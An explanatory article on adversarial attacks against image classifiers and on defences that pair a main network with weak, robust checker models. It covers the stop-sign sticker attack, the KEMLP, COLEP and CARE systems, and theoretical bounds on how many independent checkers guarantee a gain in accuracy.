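# Weak auxiliary models as checkers for a main neural network: the idea and its limits

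## What does it mean for a weak model to check a stronger one?

A neural network that recognises images can be right about almost every ordinary photograph and still fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to one. One family of defences leaves the network unchanged and adds simpler models, each with a related task. The network, whose answer the system needs, is called the main model, and the simpler models are called checkers. The system compares the checkers' answers with the main model's. If the answers cannot all be true, at least one model is wrong, and the system can raise an alarm or overrule the main model.

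Road signs are the usual example. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti. They optimised the pattern over many photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles, until it worked on most of them. Their target was LISA-CNN, a small classifier for 17 kinds of American road sign that got 91% of its test images right. In the lab test, LISA-CNN labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions. The researchers then drove towards the sign with a smartphone camera on the car and classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN labelled 84.8% of these frames "Speed Limit 45". On the same drive past a clean sign, it labelled every frame "Stop".

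The attack was easier because the attackers had built the classifier themselves, knew its weights, and cropped each picture by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, the share of "Speed Limit 45" answers fell to about 70%, though 90% of the answers were still wrong. A car also has to find a sign before it can classify it, and another group argued at the time that this kind of attack failed against object detectors. Eykholt and colleagues later reported an improved version that worked on one such detector.

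The stickers did not change the outline of the stop sign, so it still had eight sides. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) starts from this kind of fact and turns the idea of checkers into a full system. Suppose a second detector only looks for octagons, perhaps with traditional computer vision techniques, and the system also has the rule that a stop sign is an octagon. If the main model mistakes a rectangular speed-limit sign for a stop sign, the missing octagon exposes the mistake. The sticker attack causes the opposite error, in which the main model outputs "Speed Limit 45" but the checker finds an octagon. Catching that error takes another rule, for instance that speed-limit signs are rectangles.

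### Attacks, budgets and false alarms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers usually cap the size of the change, and they call this cap the perturbation budget, written ε. For images, the most common budget limits how much each colour value can change. These values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8, which rarely alters what a person sees. Stickers do not fit this scheme because they change a few regions of the image by large amounts.

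In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can use them to calculate which way to nudge each pixel to increase the model's error. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, or prepares the attack on a substitute model and tries it on the real one. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. An adaptive attacker facing the octagon detector would try to fool both models at once.

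Clean accuracy is a model's share of right answers on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy is its share on attacked ones. A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and the budget used to measure it. It is also an upper bound unless it comes with a proof, because a better attack than those tried may exist.

Evaluating a system that raises alarms also requires its false alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging an input. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) scores how well the boxes from an object detector match the outlines from a segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels belonging to each object. In one example, flagging every image that scores below 0.75 would trigger false alarms on clean images, while a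 threshold of 0.2 would miss attacked images.

The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a good AUC can still be unusable, because the system has to run at one threshold. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% means 18 false alarms a minute.

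### Two senses of "weak"

A model can be weak because it is often wrong or knows little, or because it is easy to fool, and it can have either weakness without the other. For example, Eykholt and colleagues' second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, correctly classified 99.4% of their own clean stop-sign photographs. But when they put stickers on a stop sign, the classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the lab positions and misclassified it in 87.5% of the frames from a moving car.

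The octagon detector should be less accurate than the main network but harder to fool. It cannot tell a limit of 45 from a limit of 65, and it may miss a real octagon in poor light. But an attacker probably has to interfere with the edge of the sign to hide the octagon, and stickers on its face don't do that. Gürel and colleagues describe the checkers they want as "weak" in accuracy but "robust". They consider a checker robust if it performs about as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones.

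A checker that is right on 70% of clean images and 68% of attacked ones (invented figures) is a poor classifier, but it still supplies information when the main model has failed, which is when a checker is needed. A checker that drops from 99% to 5% supplies none, and it may do harm if the attack pushes it to an answer that fits the main model's mistake and the system treats their agreement as confirmation. Gürel and colleagues also argue that moderately robust checkers can help if there are enough of them, but this assumes the models make errors independently.

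### Raising an alarm and replacing the answer

A checker can detect an error without knowing how to correct it. To raise an alarm, it only has to disagree with the main model, even if its own output is also wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that an attack can be detected even when it fools both models, provided their outputs don't match. In one of their tests, images altered to attack an object detector also misled a segmentation model with a similar design, but the object detector reported far more objects than the segmentation model did, especially riders and motorcycles. A checker used only for detection can therefore be easier to fool than one used for correction, at least until an attacker starts trying to make the two outputs agree.

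An alarm needs a person or system that can respond to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, made up of several models, that passes the cases it is unsure of to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Analysts can tolerate that ratio, but a self-driving car at a junction has no one to pass an uncertain case to.

Correcting an error takes more than detecting one, because the system must decide which model to believe and then choose the right label. On American roads, recognizing an octagon is nearly enough to do this, since that shape is reserved for stop signs, but a rectangle could be any of many signs.

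Disagreement between two models doesn't by itself show which one is right. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four image classifiers with good robust accuracy and searched for pictures that two of them would label differently with high confidence. They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Each classifier, on the pictures made to split it from another, predicted the choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average has to be near a half, because when two models give opposite answers, exactly one can match the person. But none of the four classifiers was reliably the one to trust. A system that only flagged disagreements would have been correct to flag every picture, but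 one that had to pick a winner would have done no better than chance by always siding with the same model.

All this makes detection look like much the easier job. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that in one important sense it isn't. Call a detector robust at distance ε on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects the input. From such a detector one can construct a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2:

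1. Give the detector the possibly altered image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of that image for a version that it accepts, and use the label of that version.

The search always finds a point the detector accepts, because the clean original lies within ε/2 of the perturbed input. The label it returns is also correct, because any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector's robustness covers that whole region. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

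Nobody could run this classifier, since the search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr instead uses the theorem to judge whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Detecting or correctly classifying 90% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known without extra training data had about 79%. The implied classifier's heavy computation might in principle explain such a gap, but the evidence Tramèr cites suggests that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr re-examined, 12 had results that implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art.

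A main model with a checker and an alarm rule is a detector in this sense, so the same suspicion applies to it. But the theorem concerns performance against every possible change within the budget, so it doesn't limit how well a checker does against attackers who don't know it is there.

### Why the checker has a different task

The obvious way to check a model is to train a second one for the same job and compare their outputs. This works reasonably well against ordinary mistakes, and it is the idea behind an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models or takes a vote among them. Some of the models' mistakes cancel out because the models don't all make the same ones.

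Different models tend to make the same mistakes when attacked. Vassilev and colleagues review evidence that models with the same task learn similar boundaries between categories, so an attack on one often works on another. Researchers have also found single perturbations that make one network misclassify most images and that carry over to networks of other designs. Two sign classifiers may therefore both misread an altered sign as "Speed Limit 45", and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

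An octagon detector has no "Speed Limit 45" output for an attack to target. To pass off a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the attacker must find a single set of changes to the image that makes the main model classify it as a speed limit sign and keeps the checker from detecting an octagon. This is harder than fooling the main model alone, though not impossible. The system also doesn't treat the checker's answer as a vote, because a missing octagon is strong evidence against a stop sign but does little to show whether the limit is 45 or 65.

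But a different task is not enough. Chen and colleagues attacked eleven models one at a time, with a budget of 16/255, and measured each attack's effect on the other ten. The table shows an attack on an object detector with a ResNet-50 backbone (the layers that turn pixels into features, beneath the task-specific layers). Scores are mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds objects, out of 100.

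| Model | Task | Backbone | Clean score | Score under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the target) | object detection | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| Faster R-CNN | object detection | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Mask2Former | segmentation | Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 |

The segmentation model with the target's type of backbone lost over nine tenths of its score, even though its task was different. The object detector with the same task as the target but another backbone kept more than half. So most of the protection here came from a difference in how the models process the image, and an octagon detector built on the main model's backbone might well fail when the main model does. This supports the suggestion to build the checker with older techniques.

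### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

A separate checker would not be worth building if engineers could make the main model robust. The standard method is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. This makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. Under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, the robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28%, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images.

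On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of everyday photographs, the 30 robust models average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy at half the budget. Ordinary models with the same or closely related architectures have clean accuracies 8.5 points higher on average. Some robust models do much better than average. The strongest of the four that Reznik and colleagues used, a large network called Swin-L, has 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy at the same budget. Among the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, a hybrid of a robust classifier and a non-robust one loses the least clean accuracy, 4.27 points compared with the best ordinary model.

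These figures also describe an easy version of the problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved" after a decade of work. They consider it necessary but not sufficient for security, since real attackers don't have to keep their changes to an image within a set limit. Gürel and colleagues write that a model trained to resist one type of attack usually stays vulnerable to others.

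A checker avoids some of these problems. It doesn't require retraining the main model, so clean accuracy suffers only when the system overrules a right answer or raises a false alarm. A stop sign also has eight sides whether the attacker uses stickers, pixel noise or some method that nobody has trained against. But the octagon detector may still fail to find those sides. Vassilev and colleagues note a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

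## How are the checkers' answers combined with the main model's?

A system with one main model and a dozen checkers produces many answers for each image, and some of them will conflict under attack. The reasoning component combines them into a single label. The models don't all answer the same question, so a plain majority vote would work poorly. Gürel and colleagues instead use a weighted vote in their Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP). Logical rules determine which way each checker can vote, and training data determine how much each vote counts.

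### Permissive and preventive checkers

When the task is to decide whether an image shows a stop sign, the word STOP is a sufficient feature, because a sign with that word on it is a stop sign. A checker that looks for a sufficient feature is permissive. Its "yes" is evidence for the label, but the image may still show a stop sign when the checker answers "no", because mud or glare may have hidden the letters.

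A stop sign must have an octagonal outline, so the outline is a necessary feature. A checker that looks for a necessary feature is preventive. If it finds no octagon, that is evidence against the "stop sign" label, but finding one doesn't confirm the label if other signs can be octagonal too. Where only stop signs are octagonal, the outline is both necessary and sufficient, and KEMLP uses two separate octagon detectors, one for the necessary condition and one for the sufficient condition.

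### From rules to a weighted vote

KEMLP gives each model a factor, a function that equals 1 if the model's answer fits a proposed output and 0 if it doesn't. Write o for the proposed output, m for the main model's answer, p for a permissive checker's answer and q for a preventive checker's, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The main model's factor is 1 when o = m. A permissive checker's factor is 1 when "p implies o" is true, and a preventive checker's is 1 when "o implies q" is true. The probability of an output is then

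P(o) ∝ exp( b(o) + w₀{o = m} + Σ wᵢ{pᵢ ⇒ o} + Σ wⱼ{o ⇒ qⱼ} )

Curly brackets stand for the factors, each w is a weight, and b(o) is a constant for each output. The sign ∝ means that dividing the values for o = 1 and o = 0 by their sum gives the probabilities.

An implication is false in only one case, when its first half is true and its second half is false. That is why each checker can vote in only one direction:

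| Model and answer | Factor if the output is "stop sign" | Factor if it is "not a stop sign" | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, yes | 1 | 0 | +w₀ |
| Main model, no | 0 | 1 | −w₀ |
| Permissive checker, yes | 1 | 0 | +w |
| Permissive checker, no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preventive checker, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preventive checker, no | 0 | 1 | −w |

The score in the last column is the exponent for "stop sign" minus the exponent for "not a stop sign". Written out in full, with b for the difference between the two constants, it is

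score = b + w₀(2m − 1) + Σ wᵢpᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

The system outputs "stop sign" if the score is above zero, and the probability it assigns to that answer is 1/(1 + e^−score).

Suppose the main model has a weight of 2, both octagon detectors have a weight of 3, and b is zero. If an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign and the main model no longer recognises it, the main model contributes −2. Both detectors still find the octagon, so the permissive one contributes +3 and the preventive one contributes nothing. The score is +1, and the system outputs "stop sign" with a probability of 73%. If the main model instead mistakes an altered speed-limit sign for a stop sign, it contributes +2. Neither detector finds an octagon, so the permissive one contributes nothing and the preventive one contributes −3. The score is −1, and the system rejects the label.

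If neither detector is confident enough to vote, perhaps because the light is poor, the system uses the main model's answer. This protects accuracy on clean inputs, because a detector that doesn't vote can't overrule a correct answer.

With more than two labels, the system computes the exponent for each label and picks the label with the highest one. Gürel and colleagues call this a simple extension and present their theory for the binary case.

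KEMLP's approach is related to weak supervision, a way of labelling training data cheaply. In data programming, a form of weak supervision that Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, people write short, unreliable rules that either vote on an example's label or abstain. A statistical model combines the votes into noisy labels, which are used to train another model. KEMLP instead combines votes at prediction time, to improve robustness.

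### The road-sign system

Gürel and colleagues built KEMLP for 12 of the 43 types of sign in GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German road signs. Its 19 models include the main model, GTSRB-CNN, a design that Eykholt and colleagues had fooled with stickers. Eight preventive checkers each look for one border pattern (a combination of shape and colour). Six of these patterns each appear on only one type of sign, as the octagon does on the stop sign, so six permissive checkers look for those as well.

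The other six signs don't have unique borders. For example, the speed limit signs for 20, 50 and 120 all have the same round border. The permissive evidence for these six has to come from what is on the sign. Three checkers look for a blank circle or for one of two arrows, and a fourth reads the digits. Each of the 12 signs therefore has one permissive rule and one preventive rule.

Each checker receives a different input than the main model does, though all except the digit reader have the same network design as the main model. The different inputs may make the shared design less of a problem than Chen and colleagues' results on shared backbones suggest. GrabCut, an older image-processing method that uses no neural network, first separates the sign from the background. For a border checker, the system then keeps only the border pixels, which removes any sticker on the face of the sign. For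 a content checker, it keeps the inside of the sign and reduces it to outlines with an edge filter. Gürel and colleagues show attacked images from which these steps still extract a usable border and content, but their attacks targeted the main model or a copy of the pipeline, not GrabCut itself.

### Training a one-sided checker

An ordinary octagon detector misses some octagons and reports some that aren't there. To make a checker permissive or preventive, Gürel and colleagues skew the loss, the penalty that training minimises.

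For a permissive checker, training penalizes a false "yes" far more than a miss. The resulting detector overlooks many octagons but is nearly always right when it reports one. For a preventive checker, training penalizes a miss far more than a false "yes". This detector seldom misses an octagon, so its "no" is reliable, but it also accepts some other shapes.

Because of this skew, the two octagon detectors differ in which of their answers can be trusted, and that matters more than the form of the rules. A preventive checker's term in the score, −w(1 − q), equals wq − w. The −w is the same for every image, so the constant b can absorb it, leaving wq, which has the same form as a permissive checker's term. Once training has set b, the two kinds of factor are therefore interchangeable.

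### Learning the weights

Training sets the weights and constants by maximum likelihood, which means it looks for the values that make the correct labels of the training images as probable as possible. If the models make their errors independently, one can calculate what a checker's weight should be.

Suppose a permissive checker outputs "yes" for 60% of stop signs (its truth rate) and for 2% of other signs (its false rate). A "yes" is then 30 times as likely from a stop sign as from another sign, and the natural logarithm of 30 is 3.4. A "no" is 0.4/0.98 times as likely, which has a logarithm of −0.9. The best fit adds the −0.9 to the constant b and gives the checker a weight of 4.3, the difference between the two logarithms. A "no" adds nothing further to the score, but it still carries some information because the score starts 0.9 lower than it would without the checker.

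The same calculation can give the main model too much weight. If the main model is right in the same share r of training cases for every true answer, its weight is log(r/(1 − r)), which is 4.6 at 99% and grows without limit as r approaches 100%. The main model is almost perfect on clean images, so Gürel and colleagues found that training on clean data always gave it a dominant weight. The combined system then simply followed the main model, which is useless when the main model is under attack.

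To fix this, they add artificial attacks to the training set by randomly flipping the main model's answers. The combined model can predict the correct labels in these cases only if training gives the checkers some weight. In the idealised formula, the main model's weight drops to 1.4 if its answers are right 80% of the time after the flips, and to zero if they are right 50% of the time.

The method needs no real adversarial examples, so it takes little computation. But it simulates attacks by flipping only the main model's answers, so the resulting weights are suited to checkers that are as reliable under attack as they are on ordinary images.

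Second, the share of artificial attacks is a guess about how often real attacks will occur, which the attacker decides. Gürel and colleagues tried eleven shares from 0 to 1 and reported results for the one that worked best in each kind of test: 0.8 for white-box pixel attacks, 0.4 for stickers, and 0.2 for black-box attacks and natural corruptions such as fog. A defender has to choose one share in advance, so the paper's tests with the share fixed at 0.5 for every attack are closer to real use.

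### When the models output probabilities

KEMLP uses only each model's "yes" or "no". *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) passes the models' probabilities to the reasoning component instead. It considers every combination of true and false for the statements involved. Each combination is often called a possible world. A world's score is the probability that the models assign to it, multiplied by e^w for every rule that holds in it, where w is the rule's weight. The corrected probability of "stop sign" is the total score of the worlds with a stop sign divided by the total score of all worlds.

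In one example, an attacker has altered a speed-limit sign so that the main model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9. The attack hasn't affected the octagon detector, which gives "octagon" a probability of 0.0. The only rule is that a stop sign is an octagon.

| Stop sign? | Octagon? | Probability from the models | Does the rule hold? | Value after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.0 = 0 | yes | 0 |
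| yes | no | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 | no | 0.9 |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.0 = 0 | yes | 0 |
| no | no | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 | yes | 0.1·e^w |

The corrected probability of a stop sign is therefore 0.9/(0.1·e^w + 0.9). At w = 0 the rule has no effect, so the probability stays at 0.9. It falls to about 0.55 at w = 2 and 0.31 at w = 3. The two remaining worlds are equally likely at w = ln 9, or about 2.2, and above that value a stop sign is no longer the more likely answer.

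This is another form of KEMLP's vote. The main model's odds of 9 to 1 add ln 9 to the score, and the preventive checker subtracts w. If the octagon detector's output were 1.0, the probability would stay at 0.9 whatever the weight, because a preventive checker's "yes" adds nothing. A permissive rule instead raises the score when its checker's answer is "yes". If the main model gives a stickered stop sign a probability of only 0.1 and a second model is certain that the sign reads STOP, a permissive rule with w = 3 raises the probability to 0.69.

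A larger weight gives more protection against attacks on the main model, but it also makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. If the octagon detector wrongly outputs 0.0 for a real stop sign, a rule with w = 3 still cuts a correct 0.9 to 0.31. Kang and colleagues fixed every weight at 1.5 in their experiments. At that value, the 0.9 falls to 0.67, so the system would still favour "stop sign". Whether the top label changes matters less for their system than it would for KEMLP, because theirs outputs a set of plausible labels, and a lower probability can be enough to change which labels are in the set.

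Using probabilities has another drawback under attack. The main model's vote grows with its confidence, which the attacker can influence, whereas in KEMLP the vote has a fixed size. If the attacker raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.999, the w needed to flip the answer rises from 2.2 to 6.9. At w = 3, the wrong answer would still have a probability of 0.98 after correction.

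### The cost of exact reasoning

A Markov logic network is a list of weighted logical rules used to score possible worlds in this way. Richardson and Domingos introduced these networks in 2006. The weights make the rules soft, meaning that a world that breaks a rule becomes less likely but not impossible.

The difficulty is that the number of worlds doubles with each added statement. Two statements give four worlds. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 163 statements such as "this is a panda" and "this is furry". Even counting only the worlds with exactly one of the 50 animals, there are about 5 × 10³⁵. Exact inference in a Markov logic network is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and nobody knows an efficient general method.

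Kang and colleagues say that KEMLP also needs this exponential amount of computation, but its formula doesn't require it. KEMLP takes the checkers' answers as given and compares only the possible outputs, so it needs little more than one addition per model. In exchange, it can't correct the checkers or use rules that connect them to each other. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks is to recognise 50 five-letter words from pictures of their letters. Three letters are enough to identify any of the words, so they can write rules such as "d in first place, a in fourth and m in fifth implies *dream*". KEMLP has one factor for each model, so it can't express such a rule directly.

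CARE gets round the cost by approximation. Its reasoning component is a graph neural network with one node for each statement and a connection between any two statements that share a rule. The models' confidences go in, and corrected probabilities come out. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the rule weights fixed, it adjusts the graph network so that its output comes as close as possible to the Markov logic network's distribution. It also rewards the graph network for giving the true labels a high probability.
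2. With the graph network fixed, it adjusts the rule weights to fit the graph network's output. The exact calculation would again need a sum over all worlds, so it uses a cheaper substitute that predicts each statement from the rules it appears in.

After training, the computation needed for a prediction grows only in proportion to the number of rules, which is 1,590 in the animal system. In exchange, the reasoning contains some error. The graph network also treats the corrected answers as independent of each other, although they aren't independent in the exact distribution. Because the network is trained on the true labels as well as the rules, part of any improvement may come from ordinary learning rather than logic.

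COLEP computes the sum over worlds exactly by arranging it to need fewer operations. Multiplying out (a + b)(c + d)(f + g) gives eight products, but adding inside the brackets first takes only three additions and two multiplications. With 20 such brackets, this replaces about a million products with 20 additions and 19 multiplications. If every rule links the main label to a single attribute, the sum over worlds factors in this way for each label. A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that uses this structure to compute the exact answer in one pass. The circuit can still become exponentially large when the rules link many attributes to one another.

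Kang and colleagues keep their circuits simple by using a separate one for each type of knowledge. For road signs, they have one circuit for shape, one for border colour and one for content, with 28 rules across the three. They average the circuits' outputs, giving more weight to the more accurate circuits. Averaging changes the probability less than adding votes does. Suppose three checkers, one in each circuit, all contradict "stop sign" with certainty, and each rule has a weight of 1.5. Each circuit then lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.67, so the average is also 0.67. If the same three rules were in a single circuit, the probability would fall to 0.09.

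Both methods still require someone to write the rules. Gürel and colleagues left out 31 of the 43 German sign types because covering them would have taken too much engineering, and they doubt that a universal recipe exists. Zhang and colleagues had less work to do because their animal photographs came with a list of attributes for each species, which supplied 1,562 rules, such as "a raccoon is grey". They built the other 28, including "a big cat is a lion or a tiger", from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

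## Under what conditions do weak checkers provably help?

Adding checkers can make a system worse, because a checker will sometimes overrule a main model that was right. Gürel and colleagues therefore looked for conditions under which KEMLP, their weighted vote, is certain to beat the main model alone. Their theorems allow the checkers to be poor classifiers but require their mistakes to be independent of one another, and an attack on the input can easily break that independence.

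### Truth rates and false rates

A KEMLP checker votes in only one direction, so a single accuracy figure wouldn't show how useful it is. Gürel and colleagues instead describe each checker by its truth rate, α, which is how often it votes when it should, and its false rate, e, which is how often it votes when it shouldn't.

For a permissive octagon detector, α is the share of stop signs that get a "yes" and e is the share of other signs that do. For a preventive detector, α is the share of other signs that get a "no" and e is the share of stop signs that do. α and e needn't add up to 1. A cautious detector that votes on 30% of the signs it should and only 1% of those it shouldn't would still be useful.

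An attack can change both rates, which limits how much weight a checker should get. The permissive checker in the earlier example had a truth rate of 60% and a false rate of 2%, which gave it a weight of 4.3. If an attack lowered its truth rate to 50% and raised its false rate to 10%, the weight based on those rates alone would be only 2.2. The best weight for a mixture of clean and attacked images lies between the two.

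To compare whole systems, Gürel and colleagues use weighted robust accuracy:

weighted robust accuracy = (share of clean inputs × clean accuracy) + (share of attacked inputs × robust accuracy)

A main model that is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones is 50% accurate if half of the inputs are attacked, and 90% accurate if a tenth are.

### The checkers have to be right on average

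The independence assumption is conditional on the true label and applies separately to clean and attacked inputs. For example, if an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign and one detector misses the octagon, the assumption implies that this miss doesn't change the probability that the next detector will miss it too.

Theorem 1 uses this assumption to bound the accuracy of the whole system, starting from the score that KEMLP compares with zero. For the checker with rates of 60% and 2%, a vote adds 3.4 to the score and a silence subtracts 0.9. On stop signs, the checker therefore moves the score towards the right answer by an average of 0.6 × 3.4 − 0.4 × 0.9, or about 1.7. On other signs, it moves the score towards the right answer by an average of about 0.8.

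Write μ for a lower limit on the average score in favour of the right answer, with all the models included. Write v² for the sum of the squares of the largest difference that each model's answer can make. Then

weighted robust accuracy ≥ 1 − average of exp(−2μ²/v²)

where the average runs over clean and attacked inputs and over both possible true answers. With more checkers of similar quality, μ grows in proportion to their number, but the random scatter around the average grows only with the square root of their number. The chance that bad luck pushes the score to the wrong side of zero therefore shrinks exponentially.

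The proof requires μ to be positive in each of these cases. On attacked images, the main model usually moves the score towards the wrong answer, so the checkers have to outweigh it, which they can do only if they still vote more often when they should than when they shouldn't. If an attack pushes their truth rates below their false rates, the average vote favours the wrong answer, and adding more such checkers drives robust accuracy towards zero.

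Theorem 1 also assumes ideal weights. In the proof, a checker's weight may depend on the other checkers' outputs, but KEMLP learns one fixed weight for each model.

### A correction to the bound for identical checkers

Corollary 1 applies the result to a simple case. There are n permissive and n preventive checkers, all with the same α and e, and these rates are the same on clean and attacked inputs. Both true answers are equally common. The main model is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, and the proof takes half of the inputs to be attacked. The main model's ideal weight is then zero, so the checkers decide alone. Gürel and colleagues state that

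weighted robust accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − e)²)

The exponent is twice as large as it should be. On a stop sign, the system is wrong if the preventive checkers' mistaken votes outnumber the permissive checkers' correct ones. The correct votes are ahead by n(α − e) on average. To bound the chance that this lead disappears, the proof uses a standard inequality that depends on how many independent votes enter the count. It sets v² = n, but there are n votes of each kind, so v² should be 2n. The corrected bound is

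weighted robust accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−n(α − e)²)

Theorem 1 includes every checker in v², and its checker terms also give the corrected exponent.

A numerical example confirms that the printed bound is wrong. With 1,000 checkers of each kind, α = 0.55 and e = 0.45, the correct votes are ahead by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. The normal approximation then gives a failure rate of about 3 inputs in a million. This is far above the printed bound of 2 in a billion, but within the corrected bound of 45 in a million.

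The correction doubles the number of checkers the bound requires. With α = 0.7 and e = 0.3, guaranteeing 99% accuracy takes 29 checkers of each kind instead of 15. But the main conclusion still holds, because accuracy converges to 100% as n grows, as long as α is larger than e.

The proof also contains a smaller error about ties. Gürel and colleagues argue that correct votes outnumber mistaken ones more than half the time, however many checkers there are. With one checker of each kind, α = 0.7 and e = 0.3, this happens only 49% of the time, and 42% of cases are ties. If the system settles ties by a coin toss, its accuracy is 70%, which still beats the main model's 50%.

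### How many checkers are enough?

Theorem 2 drops the requirement that the checkers be identical, and it gives a condition under which the system beats the main model. The calculation goes as follows, once for clean inputs and once for attacked ones:

1. Take the main model's accuracy on that kind of input and subtract 1/2.
2. Add the truth rates of all the permissive checkers and subtract the false rates of all the preventive ones. Then do the same with the two kinds swapped, and keep the smaller total.
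3. Divide by n + 1, where n is the number of checkers of each kind. Call the result γ.

If A is the main model's weighted robust accuracy, the system is certain to do better than A whenever

γ > √( 4/(n + 1) × ln(1/(1 − A)) )

on clean and attacked inputs alike.

For the main model from the corollary, with α = 0.7 and e = 0.3 for every checker, attacked inputs are the harder case, and on them γ = (0.4n − 0.5)/(n + 1). With n = 20 checkers of each kind, γ is 0.357 and the threshold is 0.363, so the condition fails. With 21 of each kind, γ is 0.359 and the threshold is 0.355, so the guarantee starts at 42 checkers in total. If only a tenth of the inputs are attacked, the main model alone already scores 90% and is harder to beat, so the guarantee starts at 122.

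The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The proof gives each checker one vote and the main model half a vote, a system simple enough that we can calculate its accuracy exactly. With one checker of each kind, the system is right on 91% of clean inputs and 49% of attacked ones, so its weighted robust accuracy is 70%, compared with 50% for the main model alone. With ten checkers in total, it reaches 90%. With just enough checkers for the theorem to guarantee more than 50%, the actual figure is 99.6%. However, using only two checkers reduces accuracy on clean inputs, since the system gets 9% of them wrong and the main model alone got none wrong.

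Two perfect checkers would make this system right every time, but Theorem 2's condition isn't met until there are ten. Gürel and colleagues' road-sign system has only two rules for each type of sign. With a main model like the one in this example, Theorem 2 could not cover that system however good its checkers were, so the case for it has to rest on experiments.

### When the checkers fail together

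Suppose all the checkers fail on the same share q of attacked inputs. If the main model fails on them too, no weighting of the votes can recover the right answer, because no model gave it. Robust accuracy then can't exceed 1 − q, however many checkers the designer adds.

The table shows robust accuracy for the same simple vote, with α = 0.7, e = 0.3 and a main model that is always wrong under attack. In the last column, all the checkers fail on the same 10% of attacked inputs and make independent errors on the rest.

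| Number of checkers | Independent errors | Common failure on 10% of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 44% |
| 10 | 85% | 76% |
| 42 | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 90% |

The truth and false rates of the individual checkers don't show this problem. If 42 checkers all answer correctly on the same 70% of attacked inputs and all fail on the same 30%, each has a truth rate of 70% and a false rate of 30%, as in the independent case. But the system's robust accuracy is 70%, the same as with a single checker, instead of 99.5%.

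Partial dependence has a similar effect. If every pair of checkers has a correlation of ρ between their errors, the average of m votes varies as much as the average of only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At ρ = 0.1, 42 checkers are worth about eight independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than ten.

A designer can test the independence assumption by counting joint failures. If two checkers each fail on 30% of attacked inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on 9%. If both actually fail on 25%, the second checker adds little. But this test covers only the attacks the designer tried, and a new attack may produce a different pattern of failures. Likewise, α and e are averages over a fixed collection of attacked inputs, so the theorems do not guarantee protection against every attack within a budget.

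### Why an attack makes errors dependent

All the models process the same image, so fog or a dirty lens makes the task harder for all of them at once. Their errors therefore aren't fully independent, even without an attacker. In Gürel and colleagues' road-sign system, all 18 checkers also rely on GrabCut to isolate the sign, so if GrabCut selects the wrong region, every checker gets a bad input.

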